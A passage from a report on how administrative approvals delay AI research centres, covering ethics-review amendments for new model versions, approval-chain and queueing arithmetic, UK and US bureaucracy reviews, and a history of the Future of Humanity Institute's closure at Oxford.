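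US rules require the centre to get approval before making the change, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. Amendments are usually quicker than new applications. Indiana's took a median of two to five days, depending on the quarter. At Mount Sinai in 2025, the median was seven days for an expedited amendment and 43 for one that went to the full board. If the centre pauses recruitment while it waits, two new releases could delay the study by about two weeks with expedited review or twelve with full-board review. It could keep testing the old model, but those results will interest fewer people.

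The centre can avoid the second review by writing the protocol for a class of models. Nothing in the federal rules requires it to name a version. The protocol would instead describe what volunteers will experience, and set limits for any model the centre uses:

- The model communicates only in text, on the centre's own website, and has no record of the volunteer's earlier sessions.
- It argues only for claims on an approved list, none of them about health, voting or the volunteer's own life.
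- It never claims to be human or to have had personal experiences.
- The supplier doesn't keep the conversations or train on them.
- Before any volunteer meets a new model, staff run 200 test conversations and reject the model if it breaks a rule in any of them.
- Every volunteer learns which claims were false, including those who leave early.

When the successor comes out, the centre runs the 200 tests, records the change and carries on. It needs an amendment only to go beyond the limits, for example to add voice or let the model see volunteers' social media posts.

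The tests can't show that a model is safe. If it breaks no rules in 200 conversations, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which would mean four or five of the next 300 volunteers. The centre therefore needs a filter or a member of staff to stop a bad conversation. A model can also become riskier while following every rule, because it is more persuasive. To address this, the protocol could check volunteers a week later and stop the study if more than 5% still believe a false claim.

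Changing the model partway through a study also makes the results harder to interpret. If the first 300 volunteers used one model and the next 300 used another, any difference between the groups might come from when they took part or how the centre recruited them. Randomly assigning the remaining 300 to the old or new model gives a fair comparison, but with only 150 people in each group.

The University of Zurich already applies a similar rule. Under its *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), researchers can submit a group application, and a later change needs a follow-up only if it turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes". A new model wouldn't normally do that by itself. Approval lasts up to four years, according to the university's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025). If METR's latest doubling time held over that period,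 time horizons would grow about ten thousandfold. A checklist that covers participants but not the model's abilities seems too loose for that long an approval, so an AI centre should offer its board a yearly report.

A centre that often runs similar studies can also ask for a pre-approved protocol. The board reviews a standard design once, such as a survey or a short debate with a chatbot, and the centre submits each new study as an amendment with that study's questions. At Indiana's recent speeds, this would cut the wait from about three weeks for expedited review to less than a week. The centre must not use the approval for a study that the board would treat differently, such as one on teenagers.

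### Relying on another institution's board

When two universities run a study together, one board can review it for both. US rules generally require this for federally funded studies at several sites, unless the study is exempt. More than 1,400 institutions have joined SMART IRB, a standard agreement that lets one board rely on another, according to Minnesota.

Relying on an outside ethics board prevents duplicate reviews but doesn't always save time. At UT Southwestern, the median time for studies that did this was shorter than for full-board review in every month from December 2023 to December 2024, and shorter than for expedited review in 10 of the 13 months. But at Mount Sinai in 2025, confirming the arrangement took a median of 34 days, and researchers waited 82 days for the final letter, longer than for a review by Mount Sinai's own full board. Studies that rely on outside boards may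 be more complicated, so these figures don't show which route would be faster for the same study.

Experience elsewhere is similar. In *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, 43 of 48 Irish organisations accepted one university's approval, but they took seven weeks on average, and the slowest took 44 weeks. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* examined 150 trial sites, most of them in Australia. The median wait for ethics approval was 48 days, but two sites had no wait because they could use another committee's approval immediately.

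A centre should ask its university to join a standard agreement for sharing ethics reviews before it has a joint study to run. It should also settle at the start which board will review changes to the study. Otherwise, switching to a new AI model could require lawyers at both universities to negotiate again. An independent partner without its own ethics board can often rely on the university's board or pay a commercial one.

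## Committee approvals and how separate delays add up

A request that needs two hours of work can take a month, most of it spent waiting for someone to get to it, for a committee to meet or for an earlier approval. The waits for hiring, visas, purchasing and ethics review also add up unless the centre can run these procedures at the same time. In the example below, a British centre waits 50 weeks to start a study if it completes them one after another, and 28 weeks if it overlaps them.

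### Approval chains

Suppose six people must approve a new post in turn. Each needs 20 minutes to read the form but takes three working days to get to it, so two hours of work take 18 working days. Removing two approvers would save six working days, while having all six read twice as fast would save only an hour.

Mistakes also cause longer delays when a form needs many approvals. If each of the six approvers sends back one form in ten, only 53% of forms get through without a return. If a returned form must start again with the first approver, the average form makes 8.8 stops instead of six and takes about 26 working days, plus the time the centre needs to correct it. Sending the corrected form straight back to the approver who returned it would cut the average to 20 days.

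### Committee calendars

If a committee meets every 30 days and wants papers ten days ahead, a request that is ready on a random day waits an average of 25 days for a decision. A request that just misses the deadline waits 40 days. For a committee with the same ten-day deadline that meets three times a year at equal intervals, the average is about 71 days. If its meetings are in November, February and May, the long summer gap raises the average to about 78.

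When a request needs approval from two committees in turn, their schedules can add a further delay that neither committee notices. Suppose a department's committee meets on the 15th of each month, while the faculty committee requires papers by the 14th and meets on the 24th. Every request the department approves misses the faculty's deadline by one day and waits nearly six weeks for a decision. If the department's committee met on the 13th instead, the wait would be 11 days.

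Many committees let the chair decide urgent or routine matters between meetings. This avoids the wait but also the discussion, which is the main reason for having a committee. It suits renewing an existing contract better than deciding whether the department should host research into dangerous AI capabilities.

### Full queues

Requests also wait because the staff who handle them are busy. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one person deals with them in order. If r is the share of time that person is busy, then

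average wait = r / (1 − r) × average task length

The last column of the table assumes a contracts officer who spends an average of five hours on each contract and works 7.5 hours a day.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, in task lengths | Average wait for the contracts officer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 2.7 working days |
| 90% | 9 | 6 working days |
| 95% | 19 | 12.7 working days |

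The wait rises so steeply because an officer can't save up the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. An officer who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any spare time to clear a backlog, so small changes in workload have a large effect on the wait. If about 5% fewer contracts arrived, the officer would be busy 90% of the time and the wait would fall by more than half. If a new reporting duty took up 4% of the officer's time, the wait would grow about fivefold. A 6.6% cut in working hours, which is how much full-time staffing fell at American colleges in 2025, would leave the officer with more work than time, and the queue would keep growing.

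The model assumes a particular spread of task lengths, with many short tasks and a few long ones. If every contract took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. If task lengths varied twice as much as the model assumes, the wait would be 2.5 times as long, so it can help to take the rare, very difficult contracts out of the ordinary queue. The model also leaves out that requests tend to bunch together after grant deadlines, which lengthens the wait, and that staff may work late when the queue is long, which shortens it. An office that has just become busier may take months to build up the queue that the formula predicts.

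Most offices have more than one member of staff, which shortens the wait. When two officers share a queue and are each busy 95% of the time, a request waits about nine times the length of an average task, compared with 19 times for a single officer who is equally busy. This favours central offices, but only if their staff know the work, because staff who don't will take longer over each task and so be busier.

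Universities rarely publish how busy their offices are, so a centre can't use the formula to predict its own wait. It can still ask whether a slow office needs faster staff or more spare time. Software can also spread the work more evenly. The University of Southampton's online ethics system assigns reviewers according to their availability and the project's risk. BEIS credits it with dramatically shorter waits, especially for low-risk projects, and with saving staff time worth over £150,000 a year, but doesn't give the waiting times before and after the system was introduced.

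### One schedule for four procedures

Suppose a British centre has the money for a persuasion study. It needs a machine-learning researcher, £180,000 of cloud computing before VAT, and ethics approval. The Procurement Act covers its university, and the best candidate lives in India.

The table uses the durations from earlier sections. Oxford's mathematics department allows up to 13 weeks from the request to an accepted offer, including grading. The worked examples gave 15 weeks for the security clearance, visa and move, and 16 weeks for the tender. For the British ethics committee, the table uses the US median of six weeks for a full-board review.

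| Procedure | Length in weeks | Weeks if in sequence | Weeks if overlapped | Spare weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the researcher | 13 | 0–13 | 0–13 | 0 |
| Clearance, visa and move | 15 | 13–28 | 13–28 | 0 |
| Buy the computing | 16 | 28–44 | 0–16 | 12 |
| Ethics review | 6 | 44–50 | 0–6 | 22 |

A careful director could easily end up with the 50-week version by letting the new researcher choose the computing and design the experiment. The 28-week version requires the director to do both before the researcher arrives. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons grow about ninefold in 50 weeks and 3.5-fold in 28.

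When the steps overlap, the hire and the visa together determine the start date, so even an instant ethics decision would not bring the study forward. Three changes would each save about two weeks: using a job description that the university has already graded, writing the research statement for the clearance while the job is being advertised, and paying for a priority visa decision. With all three, the study could start after 22 weeks.

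The procedure that sets the start date can change. An American candidate needs no clearance, so the hire and visa would take 19 weeks. A graded job description and a priority visa would cut that to 15, so the 16-week tender would finish last and any further effort to save time should go into purchasing. Delays for the Indian candidate could easily outweigh the savings. If the clearance took five months, the study would start after about 44 weeks. If the candidate waited for the visa before giving three months' notice, the study would start after about 40 weeks.

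Overlapping can also waste money and create extra work. If a two-year computing contract begins in week 16 and nobody uses it until week 28, the centre wastes about £21,000. Starting the tender in week 8 would reduce the waste and still leave four weeks to spare. The researcher may also want to change an experiment that someone else designed, which could require amending the ethics approval.

A start date estimated by adding up typical durations tends to be too early, because the study can't begin until the last approval arrives. If each of four approvals has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four arrive on time is 41%. Spare weeks in the schedule protect against a late start, so a centre should be wary of a plan in which everything finishes in the same week.

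### When AI speeds up the research

AI can shorten the research without shortening the approvals. If a project has W months of waiting and R months of research, and AI makes the research s times faster, the project takes

W + R / s

If a 12-month project includes four months of research, making the research four times faster shortens it to one month and the whole project to nine. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

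| Total months | Research at its present speed | Four times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months of waiting | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Four months of waiting | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Halving the wait saves this project more time than quadrupling the speed of its research. The gap may be wider in practice, because AI can write code and analyse results quickly, but a centre that needs six months to recruit 600 volunteers will still need most of that time.

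A centre can finish studies more often by seeking approval for its next ones while it works on the current one. With enough studies in progress, it could finish one every month instead of every four months. Each result would still arrive nine months after the centre asked to begin. That delay matters little for a test method that will stay useful, but a lot for a study of one particular model.

The centre would also send the university four times as many requests. If an office that is busy 80% of the time receives 15% more work, it becomes busy 92% of the time, and the average wait rises from 4 times the length of an average task to 11.5 times. Faster research could therefore slow approvals for everyone at the university.

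AI could also help the offices. If software cut the contracts officer's average task from five hours to four, an officer who had been busy 95% of the time would be busy 76% of the time, and the average wait would fall from nearly 13 working days to under two. But the software wouldn't shorten the researcher's notice period or the 25 days that suppliers normally get to bid, and committees would still meet once a month.

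### The UK review of research bureaucracy

In the 2022 BEIS review of research bureaucracy, led by Adam Tickell, individuals who answered the call for evidence cited their own institutions' procedures more often than any other source of unnecessary bureaucracy. The reviewers concluded that universities' fear of risk had in some cases created needless layers of approval, which could cause major delays.

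The reviewers had trouble identifying the source of this fear, but people they spoke to linked it to complicated regulations and the threat of penalties. Universities struggle to judge how much checking is enough, especially for rare but serious problems such as breaches of export controls. Adding an extra signature is a natural response, because the person who adds it avoids blame if something goes wrong, while someone else bears the delay.

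BEIS recommended that universities consider letting research managers and officers approve more requests themselves. These staff usually understand the research better than senior officials, and delegation shortens the approval chain and leaves senior staff with fewer forms to read. However, a junior officer who could lose their job over a bad contract may be even more cautious than a dean. Delegation will probably work best if the university sets clear limits, for example on price and contract terms, and checks a sample of decisions afterwards. It won't help if junior officers already have more requests than they can handle.

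Some universities have "Trusted Funder" policies, which the review also recommended. They open a spending code as soon as the funder announces an award, so that recruitment can begin. In the schedule above, a 12-week negotiation over the grant agreement would delay the study by 12 weeks unless the university let the centre begin hiring in the meantime.

Tickell and his colleagues saw bureaucracy as a source of accountability, transparency, quality control and fairness that protects people and institutions, and they did not want to abolish it. They said it grows because each new rule meets a real need and nobody routinely removes the old ones. They favoured matching checks to risk. The University of St Andrews did this when it stopped sending every overseas partner a full questionnaire and asked each one only what was relevant to its work.

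The review's evidence is broad but not very precise. Just over 250 people and organisations answered the call for evidence, and those with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The reviewers could not estimate the cost of unnecessary bureaucracy because it has no agreed definition. They also didn't compare approval times between universities that had delegated decisions and those that had not.

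### What has happened since the review

The UK government published its *Government response to the Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2024) about 18 months after the review. It told UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, to pay attention to reducing bureaucracy in every new programme, and promised a temporary "red team" to look for unnecessary procedures across publicly funded research.

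The response proposed less on universities' own approvals. Ministers encouraged universities to review them but set no target or deadline. They noted that several members of the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, had delegated more decisions or were considering it. They added that universities can't always start projects early, because some funders don't allow work to begin until every partner has signed the collaboration agreement.

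Funders have made some progress since then. In November 2025, Wellcome, UKRI and three other funders launched a shared website where universities can show that they meet the funders' policies. Universities UK said the funders hoped at least 15 organisations would take part and would evaluate the site in late summer 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), UKRI also plans to speed up its funding decisions by 50%, partly by using AI and reforming peer review.

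Another part of UKRI's plan is demand management, which means limiting the number of applications. This can move work to universities, for instance if they have to choose which of their researchers may apply. An applicant might then get a faster decision from UKRI but wait longer for their university's permission to apply. *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026), a paper on university research finance, recommends that funders measure how much work they shift in this way.

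Four years after the Tickell review recommended that universities vouch for their own compliance, the same paper still lists this as a long-term aim. It also suggests why university offices might be short of staff. UK universities recovered 67% of the full cost of their research in 2023/24, down from 72% in 2016/17, and the gap they had to fill from other income grew from £3.9 billion to £6.2 billion. Charities often leave a substantial share of the cost to the university. A centre that depends on charity grants adds to the work of the contracts and personnel offices without fully paying for it, so its director has a weaker case for complaining about delays.

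### How much time American researchers spend on requirements

The best-known American figures come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of federal agencies and research institutions working to simplify grant administration. In its 2018 survey, 11,167 principal investigators, the researchers in charge of federal grants, reported how they spent their research time. Requirements took up "almost half" of the time available for federal projects, as quoted in Good Science Project's *Reducing Bureaucracy*.

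*Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) gives the exact figure as 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3% in both earlier surveys. The burden was heavier for investigators who studied people or animals, had several grants or worked at public universities, and lighter in physics and mathematics. An AI centre that runs experiments on volunteers may therefore have more paperwork than one that works on theory.

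These requirements include much more than university approvals. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing* attributes 15.4% of the time in the 2012 result to grant applications, 13.6% to administration after the award, 7.6% to reports and 5.7% to other administration before the award. In 2018 the biggest increase was in preparing reports, according to the University of Miami's *FDP Sept 2018 meeting review*.

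The figures are also self-reported, and people may overestimate the time they spend on tasks they dislike. *Results of the 2012 Faculty Workload Survey (FWS)* (Schneider, 2013) reports that only 26% of those invited responded. Investigators annoyed by paperwork may have been more eager to respond. The 2018 survey left out people who had applied for grants without success.

Above all, the surveys measure working time, not waiting. Less paperwork would still shorten a project somewhat. If requirements took up half as much of an investigator's time, the share left for research would rise from 55.7% to about 78%. In the 12-month project above, the four months of research would take just under three, assuming that their length depends only on the investigator's hours. This would save about five weeks, compared with the 22 weeks that the British centre saved by overlapping its approvals.

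### The National Academies' options

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* in September 2025. The report gives 53 options for simplifying federal research rules in seven areas, including grants, export controls and research on human subjects. It lists the pros and cons of each option without recommending particular ones. Its committee suggested that agencies make their rules consistent, match them to the level of risk, and use technology to make compliance easier.

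Much of the burden is recent. Of the federal research rules that agencies introduced or substantially changed since 1991, 62% dated from 2014 to 2024. But the committee, like the British reviewers, also blamed universities. Many interpret rules as strictly as possible even when the law allows a more lenient reading, and some small and medium-sized institutions add several layers of approval because they accept almost no risk. Simplifying the federal rules might therefore do little for a centre whose university keeps its own additional requirements.

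One option is to create a Research Policy Board, in which agencies and universities would work together on consistent rules. In 2016, Congress ordered OMB, the White House budget office, to set up such a board. OMB never did, and its authority expired in 2021. Another option is to test new procedures through the FDP before agencies adopt them everywhere. The National Academies reported that the FDP was already developing cybersecurity requirements that vary with risk.

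The other options have made little visible progress. In *Simplify Research Regulations*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the committee's chair and study director wrote that few recommendations from earlier reports had been carried out, though they saw an opportunity in the current enthusiasm for deregulation. *Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, a reply in the same publication, argued that simplifying the rules requires expert staff with the authority to do it. This is a serious obstacle while the federal workforce is shrinking, because 22 of the 53 options depend on better coordination between agencies.

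Centres applying for federal grants would need one more approval under OMB's proposed rewrite of the grant rules, which would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Boston University objected in a letter that the changes would create uncertainty and limit discovery (BU Today, 2026, *BU Leaders Ask Federal Government to Reconsider Changes to Research Grants’ Approval*). The rule was still a proposal in December (McLean, 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*).

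## The Future of Humanity Institute and its Oxford faculty

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's hiring in 2020, and FHI closed in 2024. Most of its former staff blame slow and rigid administration, but one former manager puts more of the blame on FHI's founding director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. There is good evidence for both views. However, slow rules alone can't explain the freeze, because another centre in the same faculty kept hiring under the same rules.

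### From three researchers to forty staff

FHI opened in 2005 with three years of funding from a gift to Oxford by the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), that it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and its researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books.

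FHI found it easier to raise money after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the risks of advanced AI widely known. FHI's main funders had given it a little over £4m in total between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, awarded it £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The donation behind the second award was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. The new money came with few conditions, so FHI no longer had to choose topics to suit a funder.

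In 2018 FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme, which employed promising young researchers for two years, and began funding doctoral students in fields as different as law and zoology. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors.

### What FHI complained about

The best-known complaint is about a small grant. After the funder and the university had both approved it, FHI administrator Carrick Flynn still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account in the faculty. Staff jokingly called this amount of work "the Oxford". Flynn confirmed the figure in a comment on Pablo's (2024) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which shared Sandberg's report.

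At five minutes an email, 308 emails would take nearly 26 hours. This is working time, so it doesn't show how long the money took to arrive. The university had already agreed to the grant, so the extra work arose at the last stage, inside the host department.

FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3m. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and then to its hiring freezes. He doesn't give the unspent amount. An anonymous commenter in the forum discussion put it at £10m or more in 2020, but seems to have inferred this from Sandberg's report.

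FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. Sandberg adds that the faculty's preference for conventional academic careers sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough that the faculty was used to replacing a specialist in ancient philosophy every 40 years, while FHI wanted to change its research plans as it learned more. The faculty had some reason to hesitate, since philosophers may be unable to judge a senior biologist's work and the faculty might have no use for a biologist once the grant ran out.

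The most serious complaint concerns a Covid-19 forecasting service that FHI researchers set up during the first wave. Through it, they advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn about a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit concluded that academic grant processing was too slow for a crisis and worried that it would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied.

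Some FHI staff believed the faculty's bureaucracy was causing deaths. This case doesn't show that they were right, because a forecast saves lives only if someone acts on it, and governments had other forecasters. But it is a clear example of a project that would lose most of its value if delayed.

### The freeze and the closure

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history for Asterisk magazine, reports that several former staff said relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. In the same article, Bostrom describes new rules and procedures designed "to throw sand into the gears" and says he wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

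In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote that the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. An FHI researcher said it applied specifically to FHI, in reply to some outsiders who had assumed it was part of a general pandemic pause. The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation. The hiring freeze probably did more damage than the fundraising freeze, because FHI already had money it couldn't spend.

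FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August of that year.

Cotton-Barratt sent his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and had damaged FHI by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017.

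In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, so he published it himself with an apology. In the email he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear that claim. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from FHI work and from contacting his colleagues. Former staff told Ough that when they asked about FHI's future, the university would discuss it only with the director, who was Bostrom. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

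Senior staff had been looking for a way to save FHI for some time. They considered appointing a chief executive while Bostrom continued to direct the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of this happened. They were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the connection, and Ough reports that they suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics.

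In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about its reasons. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the decision followed regular consideration of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

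### FHI's share of the blame

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined FHI as a manager in 2011 and stayed about four years, thinks accounts of the closure have been too kind to FHI. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted all their plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do and work out how to do it. Nearly all of it was possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or inform someone who needed to know.

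FHI's shortcuts had created a lot of extra work for this administrator. Once FHI stopped taking them, he regularly worked overtime to help it meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", mostly on matters with little bearing on its intellectual independence. Ough gives some examples of what irritated the university. Each was trivial but gave an administrator another problem to deal with. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI also bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

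In the discussion under Pablo's post, Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that Bostrom's poor management of the relationship would prove to be the biggest single cause of the closure. But his monthly meetings took place years before the freeze, and he doubts they would have worked later, when both sides were resentful. He was later consulted in a review of FHI's position at Oxford, before the controversy over the email, and recalls that relations were already highly dysfunctional by then.

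Flynn divided the blame differently. He wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" after a struggle lasting years, but he took Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously and credited him with helping to keep FHI alive. He compared dealing with the faculty to being caught between two belt grinders.

In his generally sympathetic report on FHI, Sandberg writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also writes that it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, because it misjudged how people would take its messages, and that it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he compared Oxford to a coral reef full of small holes where unusual fish can hide, and said that FHI had grown too big for its hole and could enlarge it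 only by upsetting the neighbours.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, is more critical. She told Ough that stubbornness is a good quality in a philosopher but may not be in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics. She also considered much of FHI's research poor.

### The Global Priorities Institute and other Oxford centres

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how to do the most good, opened in the same faculty in 2018 and later worked in the same building as FHI. It was still recruiting long after FHI had to stop, and Ough cited it as a similar centre that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI has since closed, at the end of July 2025, after seven years compared with FHI's 19. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure.

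GPI was a more conventional academic centre. Its researchers published regularly in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and it ran 20 academic workshops and a training programme that sent young economists to universities such as MIT and Stanford. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The economist Eva Vivalt, who took over later, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the autumn to teach. GPI also had some money outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2.4m for its operating costs, to be paid through Oxford and a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation.

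GPI could keep hiring, perhaps because its research was conventional, because it had outside money, or because it was easier to work with. It still closed, so publishing in respected journals does not guarantee a centre's future.

A third centre, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, left the faculty by a different route when it became an institute of the Humanities Division in October 2024. It had shared offices with FHI for years. *Opportunity*, a job advertisement from Oxford's Humanities Division, credits the change to a donation from the Uehiro Foundation. FHI had tried and failed to move to a college or to physics, but the Uehiro Centre's move shows that leaving the faculty was possible at Oxford, at least for a centre with a willing donor and an established place in philosophy.

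The faculty thus lost three centres in 16 months, but it still seemed willing to host new ones. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty. According to Ough, the lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, with an entirely new staff.

### Which explanation fits best

FHI lost projects and staff time because of Oxford's slow rules. It also lost at least one recruit because the faculty took too long, according to a former member of Bostrom's team. But FHI had worked under the same rules for 15 years before the freeze, and GPI kept hiring under them. Slow administration can therefore explain much of FHI's frustration, but not why the faculty treated FHI differently.

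Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty, which seems doubtful by headcount. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists 74 regular and 53 other members of Oxford's philosophy faculty, while FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. The directory's figures are recent, and the comparison might look different for full-time research staff or grant income. Whether FHI was too much work for the faculty depends mostly on how many administrators the faculty had, because they processed FHI's grants and appointments.

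If a researcher costs £80,000 a year including overheads, the 2018 award of £13.3m would pay for roughly 166 years of work. To spend it in five years, FHI would have had to hire about 33 more people, and each hire would have required a job description, an advertisement, a panel and often a visa. FHI's supporters and the university agree that the faculty had too little capacity, but they draw different conclusions. Two more faculty administrators, at £50,000 a year each, would have cost £500,000 over five years, or less than 4% of the award. The new AI lab casts some doubt on the claim that FHI closed because the faculty lacked capacity, unless the lab is much smaller or brought its own administrators.

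**Different measures of success.** Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's early publication record shows that it could produce both. The difference grew once FHI had money with few conditions, because it then had less reason to publish in prestigious journals. An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI. A low opinion of FHI's research would have made the faculty less willing to make an effort for it, but doesn't usually lead a department to turn down money.

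The 1996 email became public more than two years after the freeze began, so it can't have caused the freeze. It could have influenced the decision to close FHI, which came a few months after Bostrom returned. Bostrom says he asked the university and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Even if that is true, the suspension left FHI without a director for seven months while it was trying to find a new home. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022 can't have helped either, because he had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to FHI.

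**Poor relations** best explain why the faculty singled out FHI. Sandberg, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cotton-Barratt all worked there, and all three say that FHI neglected the relationship. The most likely explanation is that FHI's growth gave the faculty more work than it could handle, and years of small quarrels left it unwilling to look for a solution. The faculty is still responsible for its part, since unauthorised email accounts and a forgotten SIM card don't justify freezing hiring for years at a centre that has millions of pounds for that purpose. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had worked at FHI for most of its existence, called its closure "overdetermined" at a farewell gathering in a pub.

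### How far to trust the accounts

Almost everything known about the conflict comes from people who worked at FHI. Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough interviewed many former staff and some critics, but Timpson declined to speak and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement. Asterisk discloses that it receives funding from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor.

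The most reliable evidence comes from people criticising their own side, as in Sandberg's list of failures. Claims about the faculty's motives are much weaker. Every former staff member Ough spoke to for the Asterisk article believed the freezes were meant to throttle FHI, but an overworked faculty, or one worried about its legal duties as an employer, might also have imposed them. The faculty's minutes from 2020 would help settle this. So would the dates of each FHI appointment before and after 2018, which would show whether the faculty became slower or just had more to do.

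One case also can't show how often such conflicts happen. Centres that get on well with their departments have little reason to publish administrative histories, and FHI was unusual in its subject, its director and the speed of its growth. The case does show that a well-funded and famous centre can lose the ability to hire, and that outside funding won't protect a centre if the department controls how the money is spent.

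### Warning signs

In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many of the suggestions were about administration, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. One suggestion, which got ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents that nobody else read. A former staff member told Ough that the list itself seemed to have gone unread too. A centre that makes such a list should assign each serious threat to a named person, who then raises it with the department.

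Unspent money is easier to measure. If a centre has spent only 10% of a five-year grant after the first year, it should ask why. The cause may be a slow start or a lack of good candidates, but if most of the open posts are waiting for approval, more fundraising won't help. The funder can check this too, by asking how many approved posts are still empty and when the centre requested each one.

Extreme overwork was another sign. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles at FHI, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn confirmed this and wrote that such sacrifices badly harmed some administrators' health and family lives. Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised FHI for praising people for working like this instead of fixing the problem. Overwork can also hide how fragile a centre has become. When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered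 only a fraction of her hours.

By then the relationship was failing in small ways as well. FHI lost the ability to update its own website in 2022. Its staff shared a building with several charities but, as university employees, could not use the nap room. Neither problem mattered much to the research, but a centre that can no longer get minor things done is unlikely to get approval for a senior appointment. A centre that asks its funder to appeal to the head of the university, as FHI did, has probably waited too long, because the department it is complaining about will still have to sign its forms.

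### What worked

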